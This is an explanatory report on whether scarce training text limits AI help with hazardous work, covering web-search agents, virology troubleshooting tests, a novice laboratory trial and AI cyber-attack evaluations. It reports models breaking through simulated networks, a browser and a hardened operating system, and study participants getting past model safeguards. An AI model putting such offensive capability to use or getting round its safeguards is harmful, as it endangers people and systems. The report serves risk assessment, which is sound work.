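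Safety measures could remove some of the hazardous versions. A generator trained to refuse dangerous requests may decline to rewrite a document or leave out the worrying parts, but it is less likely to do so when a dual-use document reads like ordinary science. Developers can also filter the text, and it is safer to do this before rewriting, because removing one document prevents all of its new versions. A filter that runs only afterwards has to catch every version. If it had an independent 10% chance of missing each of ten versions, there would be a 65% chance that at least one got through. But the versions resemble one another, so the filter would tend to catch or miss them together.

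On balance, synthetic text could increase or decrease a model's hazardous knowledge. The experiments by Yang and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues do not measure this effect, because they used general text and tested only what rewriting added. A developer could estimate it by adding harmless invented facts to a few source documents, running the usual selection, rewriting and filtering, and counting how many of the facts remain after each step. The developer would then test whether a model trained on the resulting text had learned them.

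## Web search: finding a fact that appears on one page

Models store rare facts better when they are larger or trained on synthetic text, but a model that can search the web may not need to store them. In late 2024, leading models scored below 50% from memory on the SimpleQA quiz. With browsing, OpenAI's o3 model scored 95.4%, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). But a SimpleQA question usually names the person or thing it is about, so a single search often finds the right page, whereas someone with a technical problem may not know what to search for.

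BrowseComp, a benchmark OpenAI published in 2025, tests this harder kind of search. Its 1,266 questions cover harmless subjects such as entertainment, history and geography, and their answers are hard to find but easy to check.

### Starting from the answer

*Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) describes how people wrote the questions. A writer started with the answer, such as a person or a place, chose several properties that together fitted nothing else, and asked for the thing that had them all. The writers checked that another person could not answer the question within ten minutes, and that ChatGPT (with and without browsing) and an early version of OpenAI's research agent all failed.

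One published question asks for a short-lived 1990s television series whose cast included someone born in Tennessee, an immigrant from the Caribbean, and someone whose father worked in law enforcement for over thirty years. The last clue may appear only in an old interview or local obituary, and a search for actors with fathers in the police would return far too many people.

Starting with the other clues is easier. Suppose there were 200 short-lived series, and one in 20 had a main actor from the Caribbean. That leaves ten series. If each has five main actors, the searcher would have to look up 50 birthplaces to find the casts with an actor from Tennessee. If two series remain, the searcher can look up their actors by name and read about their fathers. The fact about the father is as obscure as before, but the searcher now knows whose fathers to look up.

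### Planning, reading and trying again

A search agent is a language model that can send queries to a search engine, open the results and decide what to do next. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes a research agent that changes its approach in response to what it finds. Allabadi and colleagues describe an open-source agent called ODR+, which lists the constraints in a question, turns them into smaller questions and searches for each one. It extracts the relevant facts from the pages, judges whether they answer the smaller question, and proposes further questions if they do not. When it is confident enough or runs out of time, it writes an answer from the evidence it collected.

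ODR+ is based on a simpler program, ODR, in which the model wrote one query, opened the top result and answered from that page. ODR answered none of 60 BrowseComp questions correctly, while ODR+ answered six.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, measured how much repeated searching adds. They assembled a fixed collection of 100,195 web pages, including the evidence for 830 BrowseComp questions. When they used each full question as a single query, the keyword method BM25 returned only 4.7% of the evidence pages in its first 100 results. GPT-5, using the same method, made about 23 searches per question and received five results each time. Those results, about 115 per question, included 61.7% of the evidence pages. With a newer search method that compares texts by meaning, a single query found 47.7% and GPT-5 found 79.0%.

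### A few pages instead of thousands

Each question in this collection had an average of 6.1 evidence pages, of which 2.9 contained the answer. Chen and colleagues tested models with the two search methods, and also gave two of them all the evidence pages directly:

| Model | Keyword search | Search by meaning | Given the evidence pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 93.5% |
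| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | not reported |

Even the weakest of these models could usually answer once it had the right pages. BLOOM, by comparison, answered just over half of trivia questions when its training data contained about 10,000 relevant documents for each question. The models and questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap clearly arises because an opened page is available word for word while the agent writes its answer, whereas what a model learns from a training document can fade.

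Diluting the collection with unrelated text also hurt search much less than diluting the biographies hurt learning in Gu and colleagues' experiment. Chen and colleagues added about 9.7 million general web pages, which made the collection almost 100 times as large, but the share of evidence pages in the first five results of a search by meaning fell only from 14.5% to 11.6%. However, the added pages were not chosen to resemble the evidence, and a page surrounded by thousands of similar ones would be harder to find.

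The 830 questions are also a favourable selection. Chen and colleagues left out about a third of BrowseComp's questions, mostly because o3 and human annotators could not assemble complete evidence for them.

### From 50% to over 90%

When OpenAI released BrowseComp, most of the systems it tested scored below 10%. The best, a research agent that used a lot of computing power on each question, scored about 50%. Ordinary chatbots, with or without simple browsing, scored low partly because the question writers chose questions that ChatGPT had failed to answer.

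In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported scores of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Differences this small are weak evidence of which model is better, because the tools around a model also affect its score. Steel.dev's *BrowseComp* leaderboard lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 84.3% as a single agent and 88.5% when several agents work together. It also lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 92.2%, higher than in OpenAI's own table. OpenRouter, which sells access to many models, compared four search providers and several limits on the number of searches. Its best result for Claude Opus 5 was 89.0%, with a margin of error of two to three points.

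Some of the success also comes from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) gave six models four attempts at each BrowseComp question without any tools. Depending on the model, at least one attempt was right for 20% to 45% of the questions. The paper also introduced 335 new questions that depend on little-reported facts less than 90 days old. Without tools, every model scored below 2% on the new questions. With search, scores were about 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people needed similar effort for both sets.

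A model that scored 70% on BrowseComp would therefore score roughly 30–45% on the new questions, which are probably the better guide to hazardous knowledge that a model has never learned. Rarity still makes such facts harder for an agent to find, because it cannot guess the answer and then look for confirmation. But the agent finds far more of them by searching than it could recall from memory.

Agents can also find leaked test answers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* that leaks raised scores on six sets of medical questions by up to 4%. In one older set, the agent could find the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions online. They did not test BrowseComp, so its scores could be inflated by more or less. Leaks make a test less useful as a measure of reasoning, but they also show that an agent needs only one page containing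 the answer.

### What search does not supply

An agent cannot retrieve an unpublished laboratory notebook, and paywalls still block it from reading many scholarly articles. But a user with a subscription can give the agent a copy of a paywalled article, and a free review article may repeat the important detail.

Agents are also unreliable at judging what they find. *LiveBrowseComp* removed the evidence pages from Chen and colleagues' collection and left the misleading and irrelevant ones. The models then answered an average of 6.2% of questions correctly in four attempts, compared with 26.1% when they could not search. The misleading pages had led them away from answers they could give without searching. In tests that kept the evidence, models used it less than a third of the time after finding it.

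More thorough searching can also turn up disagreements that someone has to settle. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released after o3, scored 91.4% on SimpleQA, four points below o3 with browsing. OpenAI found that the agent's more thorough research sometimes exposed possible errors in the marking scheme. A BrowseComp answer is easy to check against the clues, but when two technical sources disagree, an experiment may be the only way to decide between them, and running it takes practical skill that a search doesn't provide.

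### Why OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent as "High"

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could research a subject online, operate a web browser and run code. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had classified as "high" for biological risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, defines High biological capability as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm.

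OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this. It classified the agent as High as a precaution, and activated the associated safeguards, because its earlier models were already close to the threshold and several small improvements could together push a model past it. OpenAI later treated gpt-5-thinking, a model in its GPT-5 system, as High too.

The best evidence about browsing came from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested a version of the agent trained not to refuse requests. The agent performed at about o3's level on most tasks, but better on those that required finding and combining sources. SecureBio gave it ten very difficult biology questions that each depended on a single publication or a particular set of them. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. If the agent had only o3's 15% chance on each question, it would get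 four or more right about 5% of the time. SecureBio had also picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favours the agent. Two virologists who tested it separately found that it gave more accurate citations and links than earlier models, which made obscure publications easier to reach.

Browsing helped somewhat on multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, which OpenAI's partners wrote to be obscure to people outside the field. But the agent did no better than earlier models on 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments.

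Seven outside experts also tried the agent. They thought it could reduce days of research to minutes, and that it would particularly help graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. Less experienced users would still need practical skills and judgement. The experts found incorrect details that could cause even a semi-experienced person to waste months of work and thousands of dollars.

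### Whether people could search for themselves

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that models trained without certain biology texts could still use such material when it was in the prompt. They add in a footnote that a model with a search tool probably offers limited uplift in such cases, because a person could use the same tool directly.

This is convincing when the person knows what to search for and can understand the page. When they don't, an agent can also work out what to look for, compare what different sources report, and explain the result to a beginner. Chen and colleagues' results support the claim that an agent can work out what to look for. All their models had the same keyword search tool, but GPT-5 answered 56% of the questions and Qwen3-32B answered 3.5%, so access to the tool was clearly not enough.

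People also find these questions hard. *LiveBrowseComp* hired professional annotators with university degrees, who qualified by solving at least two of ten BrowseComp questions using only web search. They had to spend at least two hours before giving up. The best agents now answer about nine out of ten, though the qualifying minimum doesn't show how well the annotators did on average.

BrowseComp probably exaggerates the advantage, because its writers deliberately described things without naming them. A person with a real technical problem can often name at least the general subject, ask a specialist, or keep searching for weeks. In another of OpenAI's tests, experts found that the agent could effectively summarise published work on biological threats, but found no significant uplift over existing resources in designing new ones.

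The disagreement over how much agents help also matters for companies deciding whether to limit what their agents retrieve. OpenAI blocks its agent from some websites, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could give only trusted users access to databases of dual-use knowledge. These limits achieve little if people can find the same material almost as easily themselves, and more if agents help a lot. But they don't apply to someone who connects an open-weight model to their own search tool.

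A direct test would randomly assign novices a search engine alone or an agent that uses the same search engine, and check whether they complete a harmless technical task correctly. A third group could use the search engine and a model that cannot search but can explain any page they paste in. Comparing this group with the agent group would show how much of the benefit comes from finding the material. If the agent only makes novices faster, the objection is mostly right, although saving time could still matter to someone who would otherwise give up. If more novices succeed with the agent even when everyone has plenty of time, a search engine is a poor substitute for the agent.

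## Virology: expert questions and a laboratory trial with novices

The rarity argument seemed strongest in virology, because experiments with viruses depend on many specialised details, a lot of which virologists learn in the laboratory and never publish. Researchers have tested the argument there by giving models written questions about practical laboratory problems, and by observing what novices can do in a laboratory with a model's help.

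### How virologists wrote the questions

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), released in April 2025, has 322 multiple-choice questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, developed it with SecureBio, which also tested ChatGPT agent. *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (AI Frontiers, 2025), written by people involved in the work, describes the test. Fifty-seven virologists helped develop it and based many of the questions on unusual problems from their own experiments. Many questions include an image.

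The question writers tried to make the answers hard to find with a web search. If a search engine could find them, a model's high score would be weak evidence of uplift, because a novice could do just as well without the model.

Each question lists four to ten statements (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). An answer counts only if it selects every true statement and no false ones, which makes guessing nearly useless. Someone who flipped a coin for each statement would get a five-statement question right about 3% of the time.

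For a human baseline, virologists answered questions from their own sub-fields that they had not written or reviewed. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. On average, they got about 22% right.

That score understates accuracy on individual statements. If the judgements are independent, the pᵏ formula from the trivia questions applies, and a score of 22% on questions with five statements means judging about 74% of the statements correctly.

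### What models and people scored

The first results ranked each model against the experts on the experts' own questions. According to AI Frontiers, GPT-4o scored at the 53rd percentile, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the 75th, o1 at the 89th and o3 at the 95th. In 2026, Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gave scores of 55–61% for the latest models and compared them with those of teams of top virologists.

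Zhang and colleagues also tested people with little biology training. Ten participants, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, alternated between using several mid-2025 models and using the internet alone. Two people attempted each of 60 VCT questions, with up to 90 minutes per question. The last column of the table applies the formula to a question with five statements.

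| Who answered | Questions right | Implied accuracy on each statement |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet | 5.1% | 55% |
| Virologists in their own sub-field | 22.2% | 74% |
| Novices with mid-2025 models | 27.7% | 77% |
| The latest models alone, 2026 | 55–61% | 89–91% |

The novices had at least three times as long per question as the virologists, so the table doesn't show that a novice with a model knows more than an expert. The comparison between the two novice conditions is fairer, though it is based on few people. Novices with only the internet did little better than flipping a coin, which suggests that the question writers succeeded in making the answers hard to find by searching.

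### How a model could know things that people rarely write down

The knowledge may be less rare than it seems. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) mentions scientific papers, books and online discussions of biology among the training data, and the open biology literature keeps growing. A page can also be hard to find by searching without being rare, and a model doesn't have to search for the pages it is trained on. Nobody appears to have counted the documents relevant to VCT questions, as Kandpal and colleagues did for trivia, so a high score doesn't show how rare the underlying facts are.

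Models may also combine fragments from many troubleshooting discussions. The experiment with hidden cities showed that a model can combine scattered hints during training, but those hints were plentiful, and no one has tested whether this happens with laboratory problems. The high scores are less likely to come from looking up a single page, since browsing did not help ChatGPT agent with virology troubleshooting.

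The pattern of scores fits general biological reasoning better. A virologist who has never seen a particular failure can often work out its cause from how cells, viruses and reagents behave, and textbooks cover most of that. o1 and o3, which work through intermediate steps before answering, did much better than GPT-4o. However, Calderon and colleagues found that such steps also help models recall stored facts, so the improvement could come from better recall as well as better reasoning.

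The multiple-choice format probably helps too, because judging a statement is easier than thinking of it. ProtocolQA, another test of laboratory troubleshooting, provides some evidence for this. On the multiple-choice version, o3 scored 78%, about the same as experts at 79%. OpenAI rewrote some of the questions so that the model had to supply its own answer, and reported in 2026 that GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8% on that version, while experts scored 54%. Both scores were lower than on the multiple-choice version, but the newer model trailed experts by more than o3 had.

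None of this evidence shows where a model's correct answers came from. The best-supported explanation is general reasoning, with some help from the format. It is also the explanation least favourable to the rarity argument, because a model that can derive a missing detail from common knowledge doesn't need the rare document that contains it.

In another test, a long virology design task, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key scientific paper. Participants with models scored 53%, and those without scored 58%. A model seemed to add little when novices already had the right document, so their advantage in other tests may have come from models supplying information they lacked. But this is weak evidence, because the organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

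### 153 novices in a laboratory

Answering a question about an experiment is much easier than doing the experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far of whether models help with the practical work. The non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to language models and the internet. The other 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked.

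Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked on five tasks that together represented producing a virus, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The organisers told them the goal of each task but not how to reach it, and participants chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to groups. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

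Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main measure, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Largely the same models had raised novices' VCT scores from 5% to 28%.

The models may have helped with parts of the work. 68.8% of the model group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference, though it was one of several comparisons. The researchers also divided the four main tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of them.

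### Why the trial leaves a moderate effect open

So few people finished the core tasks that two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish. At the completion rate they observed, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

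The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They did this after the fact, so it carries less weight than an analysis planned in advance. They estimated that, for a typical task of this kind, access to language models multiplied the chance of success by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (about a quarter less likely to succeed) to 2.62 (more than two and a half times as likely). They put the probability of some benefit at about 85%.

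The same analysis estimated that the models made success in the core sequence 1.32 times as likely, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying the single-task estimate of 1.42 across three tasks would give 2.9, but that would be wrong because the tasks are not independent. People who are good at one tend to be good at the others, and the models did not help equally with all of them.

Even at the top of that interval, only about 15% of novices would have finished, up from 6.6%, so mid-2025 models could not turn most beginners into competent virologists in two months. A modest increase could still matter if many people tried.

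Hong and colleagues made the work easier than a real project by supplying the laboratory and materials and splitting the work into separate tasks. They also made it harder by not letting participants ask anyone for help or study at home. These differences affect both groups, so they matter more for estimating how many people would succeed in reality than for estimating how much the models help.

### Wrong advice and missing skill

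Better models would do little for novices who lack manual skill, but the trial's records suggest that bad advice also contributed to the novices' failures. In the DNA assembly task, the models often recommended the wrong materials, and the people who used them requested the correct ones no more often than the internet group did. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

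In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis of the participants' conversations by SecureBio and the RAND Corporation, a US think tank. They found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, and concluded that missing practical skill was not the only barrier. Newer models from 2026 made correct recommendations where the mid-2025 models had made wrong ones. If that holds across the tasks, one of the barriers novices faced in 2025 has already weakened. But novices could still fail with correct advice, and the analysis can't show how many would have succeeded with it.

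The errors in the DNA task probably had little to do with the rarity of relevant text. The participants had the relevant sequences, and the models had to analyse them correctly. Such mistakes come from weak reasoning about material the model has been given, so better reasoning can fix them even if the training data stays the same.

The participants could also have used the models better. Four in ten people in the model group never uploaded a photograph, although the work involves judging how cells look. But those who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have been enough.

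Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Videos can show things that are hard to describe in words, such as a movement or the appearance of a healthy culture. Such knowledge may be almost absent from a text corpus and still be freely available on video.

### Trials before and after

Earlier laboratory studies were much smaller. Anthropic ran one in 2024 with eight people and basic tasks. It found no sign that Claude helped, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes another pilot and defines "real uplift" as occurring only when AI raises an inexperienced person's skills far enough to perform a complex task competently. By that standard, Hong and colleagues' trial found no uplift on its main measure, though its count of smaller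 steps could detect progress that falls short of competence.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. One of the people who ran the Active Site trial, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), explains that such studies are slow compared with the pace of model releases. Four new leading models came out during the Active Site trial. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT, but the author considers a shortage of skilled staff the bigger obstacle. The author proposes running a trial about every six months.

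The same author points out that the trial tested only novices. People with laboratory experience can ask better questions and spot bad answers, so models could help them more, but this would be much harder to test in a laboratory.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that tacit knowledge is a much weaker barrier than safety assessors have assumed. They describe an attacker without scientific training who taught himself demanding chemistry, largely from the internet, by making choices and solving problems as they arose. They break technical success into elements that someone could put into words, and argue that a model can supply many of them. Three models from 2024 gave them guidance that they judged accurate for a laboratory task relevant to dangerous viruses.

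Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) notes in discussing the RAND paper that knowledge stops being tacit once someone expresses it in words, as happened with the laser's electrical lead. If most of what experienced virologists know can be put into words, a model could learn it from the few people who mention it, or work it out, but text will not convey that knowledge if it is mostly manual skill and trained observation.

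SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak make a related argument from their own laboratory experience in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026). They say the simplest routes to biological misuse need only foundational skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard.

The trial partly supports them. Hong and colleagues expected beginners to find growing cells difficult, because it depends on sterile technique and visual judgement that people usually learn from a mentor. More than half of the internet group grew cells without a mentor or a model. But about 94% of all participants, with or without models, failed to complete the core tasks, so basic skills were not enough for most people to complete a longer sequence.

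Sceptics have good reasons to want more evidence than the RAND paper offers. The case of a single self-taught attacker shows that such learning is possible, but not how often people try it and fail. He also worked in chemistry, and working with living material brings different problems. Brent and McKelvey questioned the models themselves, so they could recognise a useful answer and ask a sensible next question. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often lack these abilities. Michael Imperiale, the microbiologist who co-chaired the National Academies committee, stresses that producing a dangerous virus takes far more than introducing genetic material into cells.

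The trial also gave sceptics evidence that experts had been too pessimistic. In a companion study, experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to finish. Both figures were too high, and the expected gap did not appear. METR's author says that several people lowered their estimates of the current risk as a result. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* adds that estimating biological risk from the trial requires judgements about factors that the trial did not cover.

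Peppin and colleagues complained that the studies were few and small, which is less true now than it was in 2024. The largest laboratory study supports their view that models had not yet made a clear difference to novices, but it gives weaker support to their view of the future. The RAND authors make the better case that much unwritten knowledge can be put into words, but they have not shown that novices can use it in that form.

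### What developers concluded

Developers have mostly acted before the evidence was conclusive. In 2025, OpenAI (for ChatGPT agent), Anthropic (for Claude Opus 4) and Google strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. In Anthropic's trials, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using a version of Claude without safeguards scored much higher and made fewer critical mistakes than those with only the internet.

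In 2026, Anthropic reported tests with 33 participants in which biologists with doctorates wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with access to its models scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, but the graders considered none of the plans fully viable. The tests did not measure laboratory work, but they suggest that models can now help even specialists, who already know how to find and read the literature.

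These precautions depend on safeguards that the developer controls. In Zhang and colleagues' study, about 90% of the participants with models reported no difficulty getting past them. Users of open-weight models can remove them altogether. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters that refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests in the developer's tests. Reflection AI also gave the model extra training on what it calls "STEM and other niche knowledge". A developer who wants a better scientific assistant has good reason to do this, but the extra training makes specialised knowledge less rare in the training mix.

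## Cyber attacks: a field where the knowledge is plentiful

Most of the important detail in computer security reaches the web, whereas in virology people can at least argue that much of it never does. Programmers publish source code so that others can use and check it. When someone finds a flaw in a program, people usually fix it and then publish a record of what was wrong. Universities and companies put security courses online. People who enter capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into practice systems to find a hidden piece of text, often post accounts of how they did it.

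Defenders need all of this information. An administrator can't tell which updates are urgent without knowing what they fix, and programmers learn to avoid mistakes by studying old ones. When a program is open source, the corrected code is public too, so the fix shows where the flaw was.

Computer code makes up most of the roughly 200 billion non-web tokens in the part of the Apertus corpus that Altemir Mariñas and colleagues indexed. That total is in the same range as the whole of C4. Researchers have also turned many known flaws into exercises. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two public sets, ExploitGym with 869 challenges and SEC-bench Pro with 183 flaws in browser components. The supply of practice environments with a single flaw each is growing, and *RangeFactory* (2026) uses AI agents to link them into 1,148 simulated networks.

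### Flaws that nobody has described

Attackers also want flaws that nobody has reported yet, because no fix exists for them. No corpus describes these flaws, but that offers little protection, because the flaws are in the program and anyone who has the program can look for them. Similarly, a bookkeeper can find a wrong total in a shop's ledger by adding up the column, even if no note in the ledger marks it as wrong.

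The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, had several of them examine its own cloud platform. One model found a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' work and data. The route had five steps, and the model used less than £150 worth of tokens to find it. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but they thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The model is very unlikely to have memorised this weakness, since the platform's own engineers did not know about it.

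*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports a similar test on real software and hardware. Irregular gave models an objective for each product and planted no flaws. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Some challenges could be solved using known flaws, but Astra also found new flaws in a widely used database system, a browser and a phone.

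For another test, SRE-Bench, researchers wrote 19 programs privately, so no model could have read about them in training. They compiled the programs into 262 versions, and the models had to work out what each version did without seeing the source code. With four attempts at each version, Astra fully solved 99.2% and Sol 68.7%, according to OpenAI.

### Skill, repetition and automatic marking

General programming ability is part of the explanation. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the length of security tasks, in expert working time, that models complete 80% of the time. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. METR's results for software engineering in general implied a doubling time of 4.2 months. The rates may be close because security skill mostly improves along with programming skill, or because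 the same growth in computing power drives both.

Repeated attempts help too. The formula pᵏ from the trivia questions made long tasks look nearly hopeless, but it assumes one try at each step. A security agent can often see at once that a step has failed and try something else. With up to m independent tries at each of k steps, the chance of finishing becomes

(1 − (1 − p)ᵐ)ᵏ

If an attack has 32 steps and each try at a step has an 80% chance of working, the chance of completing every step is 0.08% with one try per step, 27% with two, and 77% with three. The formula overestimates the chance of success for attacks on a live network, where a failed attempt can alert the defenders. It is more accurate when someone searches for flaws in their own copy of a program, because nobody else notices the failures.

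Automatic marking also lets models learn from practice instead of documents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. The developer needs a way to recognise a correct solution but doesn't have to supply one. A program can mark a security exercise by checking whether the model has retrieved the hidden text, and software tests can mark ordinary programming tasks. OpenAI trains its reasoning models through reinforcement learning, and systems such as RangeFactory could supply exercises in almost any quantity. A developer who wanted equally reliable marking for biology tasks would need a laboratory and would often have to wait days for results.

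In a cyber attack, the model can also do the work itself, whereas the novices in the virology trial had to do it by hand. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reaches the conclusion stated in its title. Its researchers saw one model save time and money by building on what a different model had already achieved against the same target.

### AISI's simulated networks

Exercises with a single flaw test skills separately, but a real intrusion combines many of them. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May,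 a later version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. Both versions could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and AISI expected better results with more tokens.

The Last Ones was a small, weakly defended network with deliberately planted vulnerabilities, and the models started with access to it. A model that knew the common vulnerabilities and could keep track of a long task had a good chance of completing it. AISI's next simulations were harder, and the hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security controls and no planted attack route. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

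| Reported in 2026 | Model | Simulation | Attempts finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives these run counts and adds that AISI switched the internet off. The models therefore couldn't look anything up online, and no page described a route through the simulation anyway, because AISI hadn't planted one. They had to find a way through using their own experiments and what they already knew about common business software, which is well documented. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes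 AISI as saying that the models "autonomously conducted original and experimental security research". AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the simulation, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

Success was also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

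Zero Energy was easier than a well-run company network in several ways. It had automated protection but no security staff, and AISI had turned off one set of Windows defences because they did not work well in the simulation. A configuration error let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, and it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided.

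Agents still struggle with long attacks in other tests. RangeFactory tested leading agents on generated networks and found that they were much better at breaking into the first systems than at continuing through the later ones. The agents more likely had trouble sustaining a plan than lacked facts, because RangeFactory built the networks from individual flaws that were already available as exercises.

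### Why OpenAI classified Astra as "Critical"

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches this level if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems from start to finish when given only a general goal.

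Some of OpenAI's evidence came from tests in which its experts supervised Astra but could not offer it ideas or steer its research. Astra had web access and could run up to 64 helper agents at once. After 29 hours it broke out of a widely used browser, but the experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra adapted its attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's permissions.

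Irregular's results were less dramatic. Astra solved 39% of its Hard challenges and none of the seven Elite ones, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. These results don't contradict the others, since Irregular used different targets and gave Astra no internet access, but they suggest that Astra can't yet successfully attack all well-protected software.

One result from Irregular's shorter exercises may be a sign of missing knowledge. Astra scored higher than Sol at finding flaws (100% against 85%), but about the same at evading detection (52% against 51%). Security vendors keep many of their detection rules private, so the models may lack information they need. The models may also get too little feedback, because an intruder often doesn't learn what gave it away. It isn't possible to tell from these scores how much either explanation matters.

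### Industrial control systems

Rarity is most likely to protect the equipment that runs power stations, waterworks and factories. Much of it is old and specialised, and manufacturers often supply the documentation only to customers. A model's web training data will therefore contain far less about it than about office computers.

AISI tests models on such equipment with Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed the test in April, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 had failed too. These early results fitted the rarity argument, but AISI noted that Mythos Preview had got stuck in the sections with ordinary computers, so its failure did not show that it lacked industrial knowledge.

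The newer checkpoint then finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10, but with so few attempts the difference could easily be chance. The steps in the two simulations also differ in difficulty. The improvement came within a few weeks and within one model, so newly available industrial manuals are an unlikely cause.

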